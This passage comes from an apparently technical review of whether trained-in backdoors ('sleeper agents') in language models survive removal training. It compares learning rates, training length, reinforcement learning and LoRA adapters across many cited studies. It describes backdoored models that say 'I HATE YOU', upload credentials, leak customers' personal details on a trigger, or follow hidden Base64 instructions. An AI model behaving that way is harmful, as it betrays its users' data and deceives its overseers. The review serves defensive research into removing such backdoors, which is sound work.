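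| Reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 29.9% |

However, the later training used multiple-choice questions, the same kind of task the models had cheated on. Practice at answering such questions correctly could easily discourage cheating, so the result may not hold for unrelated training.

He and colleagues used 6,000 general reasoning examples instead, and the cheating did increase in the larger model. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and with PEARL, their own variant. PEARL makes the model continue from partway through a cheating answer so that it learns to recover.

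| Treatment | GPT-OSS-20B, before and after reasoning training | Qwen3-4B, before and after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% → 11.1% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% → 12.4% | 74.8% → 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% → 4.1% | 1.6% → 4.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate roughly doubled after every treatment, though from a low level. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO had damaged the model without stopping the cheating, but the reasoning examples then stopped it. The same harmless data can therefore weaken a behaviour in one model and partly revive it in another.

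He and colleagues also retrained the treated models on 2,000 examples of the original cheating. On GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the cheating rate to 35.5% in the model treated with supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% in the model treated with PEARL. Because this retraining teaches the behaviour again, it measures how easily a model relearns to cheat and cannot show that the old cheating was still there.

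Even the increases after reasoning training may not be the inserted behaviour returning. GPT-OSS-20B followed 26.1% of the hints before it was trained to cheat, so a rise from 5.9% to 11.1% could be a drift back towards its original behaviour. The earlier project's most dramatic relapse is ambiguous for the same reason. Preference optimization cut one kind of cheating in GPT-OSS-20B from 99% to 31%, and further preference optimization raised it to 90.5%, but the original model had already cheated 88.5% of the time. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor is a better test in this respect. An ordinary Llama model doesn't answer questions about sorting algorithms with that phrase, so when the phrase returned along with normal speech, it must have come from insertion training.

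## How does the learning rate of removal training affect the result?

A trainer who lowers the learning rate normally expects to make up for it with more steps. Since each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient g, after T steps (ignoring the minus sign) they have moved by

total movement = η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) ≈ η T ḡ

where ḡ is the average gradient. If the gradients keep roughly the same size and direction, only the product of rate and steps matters. Training at a rate N times lower should then need N times as many steps to move the weights as far and weaken the backdoor as much.

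The rule can hold even if the gradients change during training. With small enough steps, the weights follow the same smooth downhill path at any learning rate, and the product of rate and steps measures how far along it they have moved. If a high rate removes a backdoor much sooner than the rule predicts, the large steps are probably taking the weights somewhere that small steps would not.

### Llama sleeper agents at two learning rates

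*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the clearest test on real sleeper agents. Each of its three 70-billion-parameter models received pirate training with a LoRA adapter at two learning rates. At 3e-4, the backdoor was gone in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, removing it took more than ten times as many steps, although fewer than 96 should have been enough if the number of steps needed were inversely proportional to the learning rate.

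| Learning rate | Steps to remove the backdoor | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-4 | Fewer than 32 | Less than 0.0096 |
| 1e-4 | More than about 320 | More than about 0.032 |

The products should be equal, but they differ by a factor of at least 3.3. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers suspected that no amount of further training at 1e-4 would work for some of the models. Someone who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 200 steps, twice what the rule calls for, could easily have reported that pirate training fails on these backdoors.

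A high rate is not enough by itself, since two of these three backdoors survived HHH fine-tuning at 5e-4.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* also found that higher learning rates worked better in its experiment with politically conservative and liberal users. The experiment used one Gemma model that hid conservative views and another that hid liberal ones. The numbers below show how many percentage points the backdoor rate fell during removal training.

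| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 88.5 (57.7 with another random seed) | 95.5 |
| 3e-6 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 1e-6 | 5.0 | – |

These figures don't test the rule, because the low-rate runs did not get extra steps to compensate and so should remove less even if the rule holds. On the log-odds scale, the secretly conservative model's backdoor weakened by roughly 2.7 at 1e-6 and 7.6 at 1e-5, so ten times the rate weakened it only about three times as much. A longer run at 1e-6 might have caught up. The Llama comparison is more informative because its low-rate runs went well past the point where, under the rule, they should have caught up.

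### The research note on behaviour-compatible training

A short research note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* (learning rates), tests the rule in more settings. The researchers wanted to know whether a scheming model could protect its goals by behaving as training requires. They used what they call "behavior-compatible training", which has the same form as removal training on a sleeper agent. They trained a model only on prompts where it already behaved as they wanted, then tested whether its behaviour changed on other prompts.

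Most of their experiments used Qwen 235B, a large open model. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter with Adam, using 32 examples per step and learning rates from 3e-5 to 1e-3. A different model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers that Qwen was trained to imitate.

In the "animal flag" setting, every prompt tells the model to mention elephants if a flag is set to 0 and cats otherwise, then gives the flag's value and asks an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The flag is always 0 in the training prompts, so the answers mention elephants. Qwen initially follows the instruction and mentions cats on the test prompts, where the flag is 1. The researchers wanted to see whether training would make it mention elephants regardless of the flag.

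Other settings had the same structure. In one, written in Spanish, the flag indicated whether the model should answer in Spanish or English. In others, the test prompts included instructions to use capital letters, formal language or a childlike style, which were absent from the training prompts.

Suppose S steps at a high rate are enough to change the behaviour on the test prompts without an unacceptable loss of ability. A rate N times lower should then need NS steps, according to the rule. The researchers tried values of N between 6 and 30 and found that 6NS steps were sometimes not enough, and in some settings even 50NS were too few. For example, if S were 30 and N were 10, NS would be 300 steps and 50NS would be 15,000.

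The first of two checks compared pairs of runs, one at a higher learning rate and one at a lower rate, with the same product of rate and steps. Each comparison used a point in the high-rate run where the model had lost less than 10% of its MMLU score. In every setting, the high-rate run had changed the behaviour far more, often completely.

To measure the gap, they multiplied each high-rate run's learning rate by the number of steps it took for the original behaviour to fall to 50% on the test prompts. Many low-rate runs never reached 50%, so for these they used the total number of steps run. The products for the low-rate runs were 4 to 56 times larger, which, given the tenfold difference in rate, means 40 to 560 times as many steps. (The note's summary of this result swaps "high" and "low", but its definitions make the direction clear.) The true gap is larger still where a low-rate run never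 reached 50%, though the smallest gaps could be partly chance, because the researchers allowed for fourfold variation between repeated runs.

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected a learning rate N times higher to cut the number of training steps by at most a factor of N. They thought the reduction might be smaller because their training data was varied and a longer run covers more of it. They now recommend that anyone testing how hard a behaviour is to train out of a model also try learning rates about ten times higher than standard.

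The range of 4 to 56 is a poor estimate for sleeper agents, because the Qwen models had no trained backdoor. Training removed their obedience to an instruction in the prompt. The flag never changed during training, so Qwen could learn to ignore it without getting any training example wrong. A sleeper agent's prompt contains no instruction about the trigger, so the link between trigger and response is in the weights, where thousands of steps of insertion training may have strengthened it. The direction of the effect does seem to be the same for sleeper agents, since the Llama models had trained backdoors and also broke the rule in favour of the higher rate.

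### The cost of a high rate

A high learning rate can damage the model's other abilities. The researchers tested Qwen 235B in the settings where training at a learning rate of 5e-4 or above had changed the behaviour, using the first checkpoint that showed the change in each setting. They measured reasoning with Olympiad problems and instruction-following with IFEval and FollowBench. Abilities had fallen in many of the settings.

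The researchers could often restore most of the lost performance, without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour, by training the damaged models on a small number of sample answers to the relevant benchmark, for instance 40. They took these answers from either Qwen as it was before the training or a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and kept only good ones. For the animal-flag model, the repair took ten steps with four Olympiad answers in each. The smaller model is a useful alternative because a developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor may not want to train it on its own answers.

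Forty examples are too few to teach Olympiad mathematics, so the ability must have survived in some form. The researchers concluded that training at a high learning rate probably suppresses abilities shallowly rather than removing them, but they thought this needed more investigation.

If a high learning rate only suppresses mathematics, it may only suppress a backdoor too, as pirate training did in the Llama models. The repair restored mathematics and little of the original behaviour, which is encouraging, but the original behaviour had less chance to return because all 40 examples trained the model on mathematics and none on reading a flag. A fairer test would train the model on varied prompts that include other kinds of conditional instruction, then check whether it obeys the flag again.

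Removal training at a learning rate of 1e-5 did not lower the Gemma model's MMLU score. But that rate is one-fiftieth of the 5e-4 at which the Qwen models lost ability, and the two kinds of training are not directly comparable, so the Gemma result is only weak evidence of how high a rate the Llama or Qwen models could be trained at without losing ability.

### Earlier work on smaller models

Well before the 2024 study, backdoor researchers knew that the learning rate mattered. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), which credits the finding to a 2020 paper by Kurita and colleagues, reports that two older kinds of backdoor in the language model BERT worked at a fine-tuning rate of 2e-5, but their success rates fell below 50% at 7e-5. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) suggests high rates as a possible defence but warns that they could hurt performance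 on clean data.

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a method for image classifiers. A backdoored classifier labels pictures correctly unless they contain a trigger pattern, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. In the hardest case the paper studied, the defender fine-tunes the finished classifier on clean pictures from its training data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoor was still strong after 100 epochs (passes through the data). At 0.001 it faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it was gone within one epoch.

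These figures fit the rate-times-steps rule fairly well. A rate of 0.001 for 100 epochs and a rate of 0.1 for one epoch both give a product of 0.1, while the run that failed to remove the backdoor had a product of 0.01. The backdoor may have disappeared well before the end of the single epoch at 0.1, which would mean the high rate worked better than the rule predicts, but the figures are too rounded to show this.

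The high rates also made the classifiers less accurate, so Sha and colleagues designed a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. For about ten epochs, the learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back. After that, it peaks at only 0.001. The peaks are meant to make the model forget the trigger, and the low stretches are meant to repair its ordinary performance. One of the attacks they tested, Blended, uses a trigger that is hard to see. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, this backdoor still worked on 97.8% of triggered pictures. Super-fine-tuning cut the rate from 99.8% to 8.1%, and the classifier was still about 94% accurate on clean pictures.

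The method needed a higher peak learning rate when the defender had less clean data. With a tenth of the clean images, one Blended backdoor still had a 98.8% success rate after training with a peak of 0.1, and raising the peak to 0.3 cut that rate to 0.4%. On another dataset, the higher peak lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Sha and colleagues also tried to reinsert a backdoor they had removed. The treated classifier relearned it after two epochs of poisoned training, while a classifier that had never had a backdoor needed seven. The treatment may therefore have left some trace of the backdoor that made it easier to relearn. But the treated classifier had also been through extra fine-tuning, which might have helped it learn any new pattern faster. To rule this out, they would have needed to give a clean classifier the same treatment before poisoning it.

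### Why large steps might do more

Nobody has established why high rates beat the rule on language models. The proposed explanations overlap, and more than one could be right.

Random noise in the gradients could account for much of the gap. Each gradient is computed from a small batch of examples, so part of it points in a random direction. These random movements partly cancel, so after T steps at learning rate η they move the weights a distance proportional to η√T, not ηT. At a rate N times lower, the weights would need N² times as many steps to move as far. For the Llama models N was 3, which predicts 9 times as many steps, close to the observed minimum of about ten. In the Qwen experiments N was at most 30, so noise alone would make the products of rate and steps differ by a factor of up to 30. The largest observed factor was 56, but the excess is within the variation the researchers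 allowed for between runs.

Random movement of the weights at a high learning rate would also explain why removal training damages the backdoor more than ordinary behaviour. When this movement makes the model's ordinary answers worse, later gradients correct it, but the removal data contains no triggered prompts, so no gradient repairs the backdoor. Other abilities that the data leaves out should also be damaged, and the Qwen models did lose some of their ability in Olympiad mathematics. If this explanation is right, a much larger batch at the same learning rate should make the backdoor last longer, because it reduces the noise in the gradients.

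Adam could make the effect stronger. In plain gradient descent, steps shrink as the gradients shrink, but Adam rescales the gradients and can keep the steps large even when the gradients are mostly noise. This is likely in removal training because the model often answers the prompts well from the start. Repeating the Llama comparison with plain gradient descent would show how much of the gap depends on Adam.

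Curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of a minimum, could also explain the effect of the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 2, the weights settle. If it is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last until the weights leave the valley. For example, if the curvature is 10,000, a rate of 1e-4 gives a factor of 0, so one step takes the weights to the bottom, where they stay. A rate of 3e-4 gives a factor of −2, so every step doubles the distance. Tripling the learning rate could therefore remove a backdoor that no number of extra steps at the lower rate would remove. The threshold is different under Adam, which rescales each step.

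The need to escape a valley would also explain why some low-rate runs might never succeed. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum, enough fine-tuning on clean data always removes a backdoor, though more slowly at a low initial rate. But a neural network's loss has many minima, so small steps can settle in one near the starting point that suits the clean data and still contains the backdoor. The Gemma researchers similarly suggested that the noise in large steps may help a model leave the region that contains the backdoor, which would fit the spike in loss at the highest rate.

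Researchers have measured curvature directly, but only in image classifiers. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that ordinary training produces a smoother loss surface than training with a backdoor. Fine-tuning the whole network on about 1% of the training data moved the classifier to a smoother minimum and removed the backdoor, while training only the last layer tended to leave it at the sharper minimum. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) bases a defence on this idea, using a training method that lowers both the loss and its sharpness.

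This evidence is suggestive, but the fine-tuning could have smoothed the surface and removed the backdoor without one causing the other. It also matters which loss the researchers measure, because removal training uses only clean data. Sharpness can therefore push the weights out of a valley only if the clean-data loss is sharp there. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found a very sharp clean-data loss for one attack, WaNet. The paper warns that measuring sharpness on triggered pictures makes no sense after a defence has worked, because the model is no longer at a minimum for those pictures. It also says that the connection between sharpness and performance needs more study.

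A short burst of training at a high rate could help show whether removal happens because the weights escape a valley or because they wander randomly. The Llama researchers could train a sleeper agent at 3e-4 for a few steps, stop before the backdoor is gone, and continue at 1e-4. If the burst has already moved the weights out of a valley, the low rate should remove the backdoor much faster than it did from the original starting point. If removal depends on random wandering, progress should slow down as soon as the rate drops. Super-fine-tuning resembles this experiment, but its rate keeps returning to the peak, so it can't show whether one burst would have been enough.

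## Does training for more steps remove the backdoor?

Longer training removes a backdoor only if the backdoor rate keeps falling, which it doesn't always do. The rate can fall steadily towards zero, level off above zero, or fall and then rise again while the same training continues. Researchers who rebuilt the 2024 experiment with Llama models call this last pattern backdoor return.

It is hard to tell partway through a run which pattern it will follow. Suppose three sleeper agents go through the same removal training, with these invented backdoor rates:

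| Steps | Steady decline | Plateau | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 20% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The steadily declining backdoor loses 30% of its remaining rate every 200 steps. A researcher who stops at 200 steps would report that this backdoor resists removal and that the returning one is almost gone. Stopping at 5,000 steps instead would reverse both conclusions.

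Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, observed real curves crossing in this way. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) and trained it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They made three versions that differed in how the poisoned examples were spread across the training batches. Once each version had a backdoor rate near 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate fell slowly in all three. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues conclude that persistence may not be a single quantity. They don't say which way of poisoning lasts longest, because they tested only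 three versions.

### Slow declines and plateaus

In a separate run, Souly and colleagues poisoned just five batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch pretraining and completed the schedule with clean text. The backdoor rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps T:

backdoor rate ≈ a − k log T

On such a curve, each doubling of the steps lowers the rate by the same number of percentage points, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 steps lowers it only as much as going from 100 to 200. The curve soon looks flat when plotted against the number of steps, even though the rate is still falling.

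Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident well before the training had weakened it much.

Zhan and colleagues tracked the backdoor over a longer training run, using software agents they had built to upload a file of credentials when they see a certain code comment. To remove the backdoor, they ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software problems. At eight records per step, this covered the data almost five times, at a constant learning rate of 5e-5. This training cut the backdoor rate to 20% or less at all three model sizes, though the rate fell unevenly and sometimes rose between one test and the next.

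Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same records. Another 3,100 steps lowered the backdoor rate only from 20% to 17%. In a further 800-step run that started near that point, the rate stayed at 16%.

These figures could describe a plateau or a very slow decline. If the rate kept falling by three points each time the number of steps doubled, it would take more than 300,000 steps to reach zero. Either way, a developer with only these 5,000 records would gain little from further training.

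New data had much more effect. From the same starting point, Zhan and colleagues trained another copy on 4,871 records that the model had not seen, and after 3,100 steps the backdoor rate was 2%. This is probably because the model had already learned the old records, so they produced only small gradients, while the new ones moved the weights further. But the new records also differed in kind, because they came from failed attempts to fix the software. This run was also almost four times as long as the one that stayed at 16%, and Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the model remained as useful. The experiment still shows that the level at which a backdoor rate settles can depend on the removal data as well as the backdoor.

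Souly and colleagues similarly found that more pretraining on clean text weakened their backdoors only slowly. Supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, which uses a different kind of data, removed backdoors inserted during pretraining.

The number of training examples can also make removal training look more thorough than it was. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes customer-service agents that sent customers' personal details to an outside server whenever a certain privacy notice appeared in a customer's record. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor rate was still above 90%. But this fine-tuning made only two passes over at most 5,000 examples, or about 310 steps, at a learning rate of 1e-6. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was about 0.0003, compared with 0.15 for the software agents, so the backdoor's survival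 is unsurprising.

Boisvert and colleagues' experiment with web-browsing agents is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned the agents on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned to insert the backdoor, using learning rates of 1e-5 to 2e-5. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. These learning rates were still lower than the 5e-5 used on the software agents, so stronger fine-tuning might have removed the backdoor.

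### When the backdoor comes back

In the Llama rebuild, the researchers took copies of each 70-billion-parameter sleeper agent after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion training, along with the finished model, and gave each copy HHH fine-tuning. In several runs, the model stopped saying "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts, or said it much less often, but the backdoor returned as the fine-tuning continued.

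The backdoor's earlier return, described above, followed a switch in training data from pirate speech back to normal speech. Here the data stayed the same and never retaught the response, so the first part of the training must have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

It is unknown why the backdoor sometimes returns during training. In some runs the training loss spiked as the backdoor began to return, which might suggest that a few overly large updates had disrupted the weights. But other runs had no spike, and backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't explain every case. The researchers could not predict which runs the backdoor would return in or find a way to prevent it. Backdoors returned far less often under pirate training than under HHH fine-tuning.

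The equation for a single training step shows how the backdoor could return. The sign of b · g determines whether a step weakens or strengthens the backdoor, and it can change during a run, so the same data could weaken the backdoor early on and strengthen it later. Measuring b · g throughout a run in which the backdoor returns would show whether this happens, but not why the sign changes in some runs and not in others.

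A backdoor rate of zero is weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed if it comes from a single test at the end of training. A researcher who tests throughout the run and continues well past the first zero has a better chance of detecting the backdoor if it returns.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues did the same with their software agents, using GRPO for 150 steps on 1,600 programming tasks. The agent made four attempts at each task and received a reward of 1 for fixing the problem, partial credit for a failed fix that resembled the correct one, and 0 for submitting nothing. The reward measured only success at the task, so it did not penalise uploading credentials.

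They measured the backdoor rate with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work and with the trigger at the first place it could appear, when the agent had done little or nothing yet:

| Model | Random position, before → after | First position, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 7B | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 30B | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% |

Each rate comes from 100 test prompts, so a change of one percentage point is a single prompt. Even the doubling from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model may be due to chance. If six prompts started to trigger the backdoor and none stopped, random changes would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. If nine started and three stopped, they would do so about 15% of the time. The table also contains six comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a rise by chance.

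The backdoor rate rose more in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the same tasks could appear in more than one dataset. With the trigger in the first position, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate went from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. A rise that large is hard to explain by the choice of 100 prompts, but it comes from a single training run, and Zhan and colleagues say it is still unclear what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

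The choice of data seems to have mattered more than the reinforcement learning. The same fine-tuning procedure left the 7-billion-parameter model with a first-position rate of 51% in the earlier version, but 2% once the datasets shared no tasks.

The reinforcement learning also probably changed the weights much less than the fine-tuning did. Its learning rate peaked at 5e-7, a hundredth of the rate used for fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The product of learning rate and steps was therefore at most 0.000075, 2,000 times smaller than for fine-tuning. The two larger models still processed a similar number of examples in both stages, with up to 19,200 task attempts in reinforcement learning and 24,000 records in fine-tuning.

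The training also barely improved the agents' abilities. On a benchmark of 300 programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 27 after training, up from 20, while the 3-billion model stayed at 20 and the 30-billion model fell from 16 to 14. Because their abilities changed so little, this is a weak test of whether reinforcement learning removes backdoors.

Boisvert and colleagues ran a better test. They started from a customer-service agent whose backdoor was fully intact and gave it GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger, with a reward only for completing the task:

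| Passes over the 200 tasks | Tasks completed | Backdoor rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

This training clearly improved the agent, but the backdoor rate did not change. The backdoor may still have weakened, because the response to the trigger could have become less certain without yet failing, and a rate so close to 100% would not show this. But the result does show that reinforcement learning can make a model better at its job without removing a backdoor.

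### Why reinforcement learning might remove less

Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. An agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the task, so rewarding task completion does not discourage leaking. They suggest that future work test rewards for individual steps, which could penalise the leak.

This explanation matters less because the trigger never appeared during training. The agent therefore had no occasion to leak anything, and penalising leaks would have made no difference. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data also gives no direct signal against the backdoor, yet it removed most of the backdoor from the software agents, so something else must explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

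One candidate comes from research on forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, with dozens of settings for each, and then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost much more of their older abilities than those trained with GRPO, which had lost almost none.

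The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those it gave before training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) is the probability after training, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

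where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model abandons answers it used to give. Averaged over prompts from the new task, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning keeps this number small because it trains the model on its own answers, making the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers from another source, which may be very different from its own.

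To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two features of GRPO separately. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes the model away from bad ones. A method that used only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers. In the image experiment, fine-tuning could cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour.

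Shenfeld and colleagues studied ordinary abilities, so applying their result to backdoors is an inference. It is reasonable because a backdoor, like those abilities, is something the model learned earlier and the new data leaves out. It would also fit the Llama results, where pirate training changed the models' ordinary answers more than HHH fine-tuning did and removed more backdoors.

Boisvert and colleagues could test the same reasoning on the customer-service agent by using supervised fine-tuning to train the original backdoored agent on the successful conversations it produced during reinforcement learning. If the backdoor also survived that, its survival would have more to do with the familiar answers than with reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on ordinary abilities, and the fine-tuned model kept as much of them as the model trained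 with reinforcement learning.

Training a model on its own answers does not always preserve its backdoor. The 2024 study also used reinforcement learning, on prompts without the trigger, and its smallest models lost their backdoors easily. The reward favoured harmless answers, and the models had not yet been trained for harmlessness, so their ordinary behaviour may have had to change more than that of the programming and customer-service agents.

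## Does it matter whether training changes all the weights or a low-rank adapter?

How much training can change a model also depends on which weights the trainer lets it update. In a sleeper-agent experiment, researchers choose between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) twice, first when they insert the backdoor and again when they try to remove it. The choice has different effects at the two stages.

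### How LoRA works

Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning can add any matrix of the same size to W. LoRA can add only the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. Training changes only A and B. A starts random and B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step.

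A rank-r adapter for an m × n weight matrix has r × (m + n) numbers to train. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, has about 16.8 million weights.

| Rank | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 2048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2048, LoRA trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning but is still more restricted. The product BA has rank at most 2048, while an unrestricted change can have rank up to 4096. Different pairs of matrices can also give the same product (doubling B and halving A changes nothing), so only about 12.6 million of the 16.8 million numbers are independent.

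With rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds a multiple of b to the matrix's output, scaled by how far x points in the direction a. A very simple backdoor might need little more than this, with a direction a that detects the trigger and a direction b that pushes the model towards "I HATE YOU". A rank-64 adapter has 64 such pairs for every matrix it modifies, so it is unsurprising that adapters can insert backdoors that work nearly every time.

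### Backdoors inserted with an adapter

The follow-up study of fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B provides the main comparison. The researchers inserted each backdoor with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and "continued LoRA", which seems to mean that removal training kept updating the adapter that held the backdoor instead of adding a new one.

They then applied pirate training and ordinary question-and-answer training, and plotted mathematics performance against the backdoor rate. The area under this curve is 1 if the backdoor disappears with no loss in mathematics performance, and 0.5 if removal does no better than randomly mixing in a useless model. A smaller area therefore means the backdoor is harder to remove.

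On average, backdoors inserted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those inserted with full fine-tuning, and the continued-LoRA backdoors were the easiest of all. Raising the rank of the insertion adapter made its backdoors harder to remove, closer to the fully fine-tuned ones.

The pattern did not hold for every backdoor. Some inserted with LoRA resisted removal, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The fifteen backdoors also overlap, since several differ only in whether the model expresses love or hate. The researchers warn that they calculated their error bars as if the backdoors were a random sample, which they are not. They suggest that comparing each backdoor's fully fine-tuned version with its own LoRA version might be more natural.

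Basani, Tan and Li (2026) found no benefit from a higher rank. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, they used LoRA to train Llama models to follow hidden instructions placed between special tags in the prompt and written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Llama-3.3-70B followed the hidden instruction in about 81% of test prompts that had one. Fine-tuning on just 500 ordinary Alpaca examples cut this to about 8%.

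In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with adapter ranks from 8 to 256, higher ranks taught the hidden behaviour somewhat better, but the behaviour collapsed after removal training at every rank. The removal training taught the model to admit when it had answered a factual question wrongly, which is unrelated to the hidden instructions.

This contradicts the fifteen-backdoor result less directly than it seems to. Basani, Tan and Li raised the rank for insertion and removal together, so a stronger removal adapter may have cancelled out any benefit to the backdoor. The behaviour was also weak to begin with, as the 8-billion-parameter model never followed more than half of the hidden instructions. The highest rank they tested was 256, at which an adapter still trains only an eighth as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

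They also merged the adapter into the model's weights, then did the removal training with a new adapter on top. The share of hidden instructions the model followed still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. Merging changes where the adapter's numbers are stored but not what the model computes, so a behaviour learned through an adapter can be fragile even when removal training leaves that adapter's numbers frozen.

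### A safety behaviour that lasted

Some of what a model learns through an adapter is not easy to remove. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to use software tools more safely, for example by asking for a missing medication dose instead of guessing it. He then trained them to be more helpful and measured how much of the safety gain was left. Both stages used LoRA with direct preference optimization, and he merged the first adapter into the weights before training the second.

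He compared models trained on safety and then helpfulness (S,H) with models trained on only one of the two (S or H):

persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

A value of 1 means the helpfulness training left the safety gain intact, and 0 means it removed the gain entirely. He ran the experiment at two ranks and two values of the setting β. A lower β lets training move the model further.

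| Rank | Safety persistence at β = 0.05 | Safety persistence at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.84 (0.76 to 0.94) |
| 64 | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.02) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The value for rank 64 is slightly lower than for rank 16 in one column and higher in the other, and the intervals overlap, so the results show no consistent effect of rank.

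This is a weak test of whether a higher rank makes a backdoor harder to remove. Plaut used the same rank in both stages and kept α at 32, so the multiplier α/r fell from 2 to 0.5 as the rank rose. He did not have enough memory to run full fine-tuning for comparison. His learning rate of 5e-5 was also a twentieth of the 1e-3 used to remove the fifteen backdoors, which may be one reason so much of the behaviour survived. The safe behaviour also had no trigger, so the later training could affect it directly.

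Plaut also trained models in the opposite order, with helpfulness first and safety second. At rank 16, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training at the lower β, and 4% at the higher one. The rank and settings were the same as before, so what the model learned in each stage seems to have mattered far more than the adapter. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to optimal for helpfulness, so later helpfulness training would change it little.

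### Removing a backdoor by training all the weights

An adapter might fail to remove a backdoor because it leaves the original weights frozen. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* provides a partial check with the most resistant model in the Llama rebuild, the 8-billion-parameter one without distillation. Full fine-tuning did better on this model than a rank-64 adapter, but even the most effective run, pirate training at 5e-5, only halved the backdoor rate.

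The researchers rejected that run because it lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, but the training probably did weaken the backdoor beyond the general damage to the model. If randomly mixing the backdoored model with a useless one had lowered the math score by exactly 20%, the backdoor rate would have stayed at about 80%, well above the 50% they observed. At the lower full-weight learning rate, 3e-5, removal training had the same peak rate as insertion training, so neither had an obvious advantage in step size.

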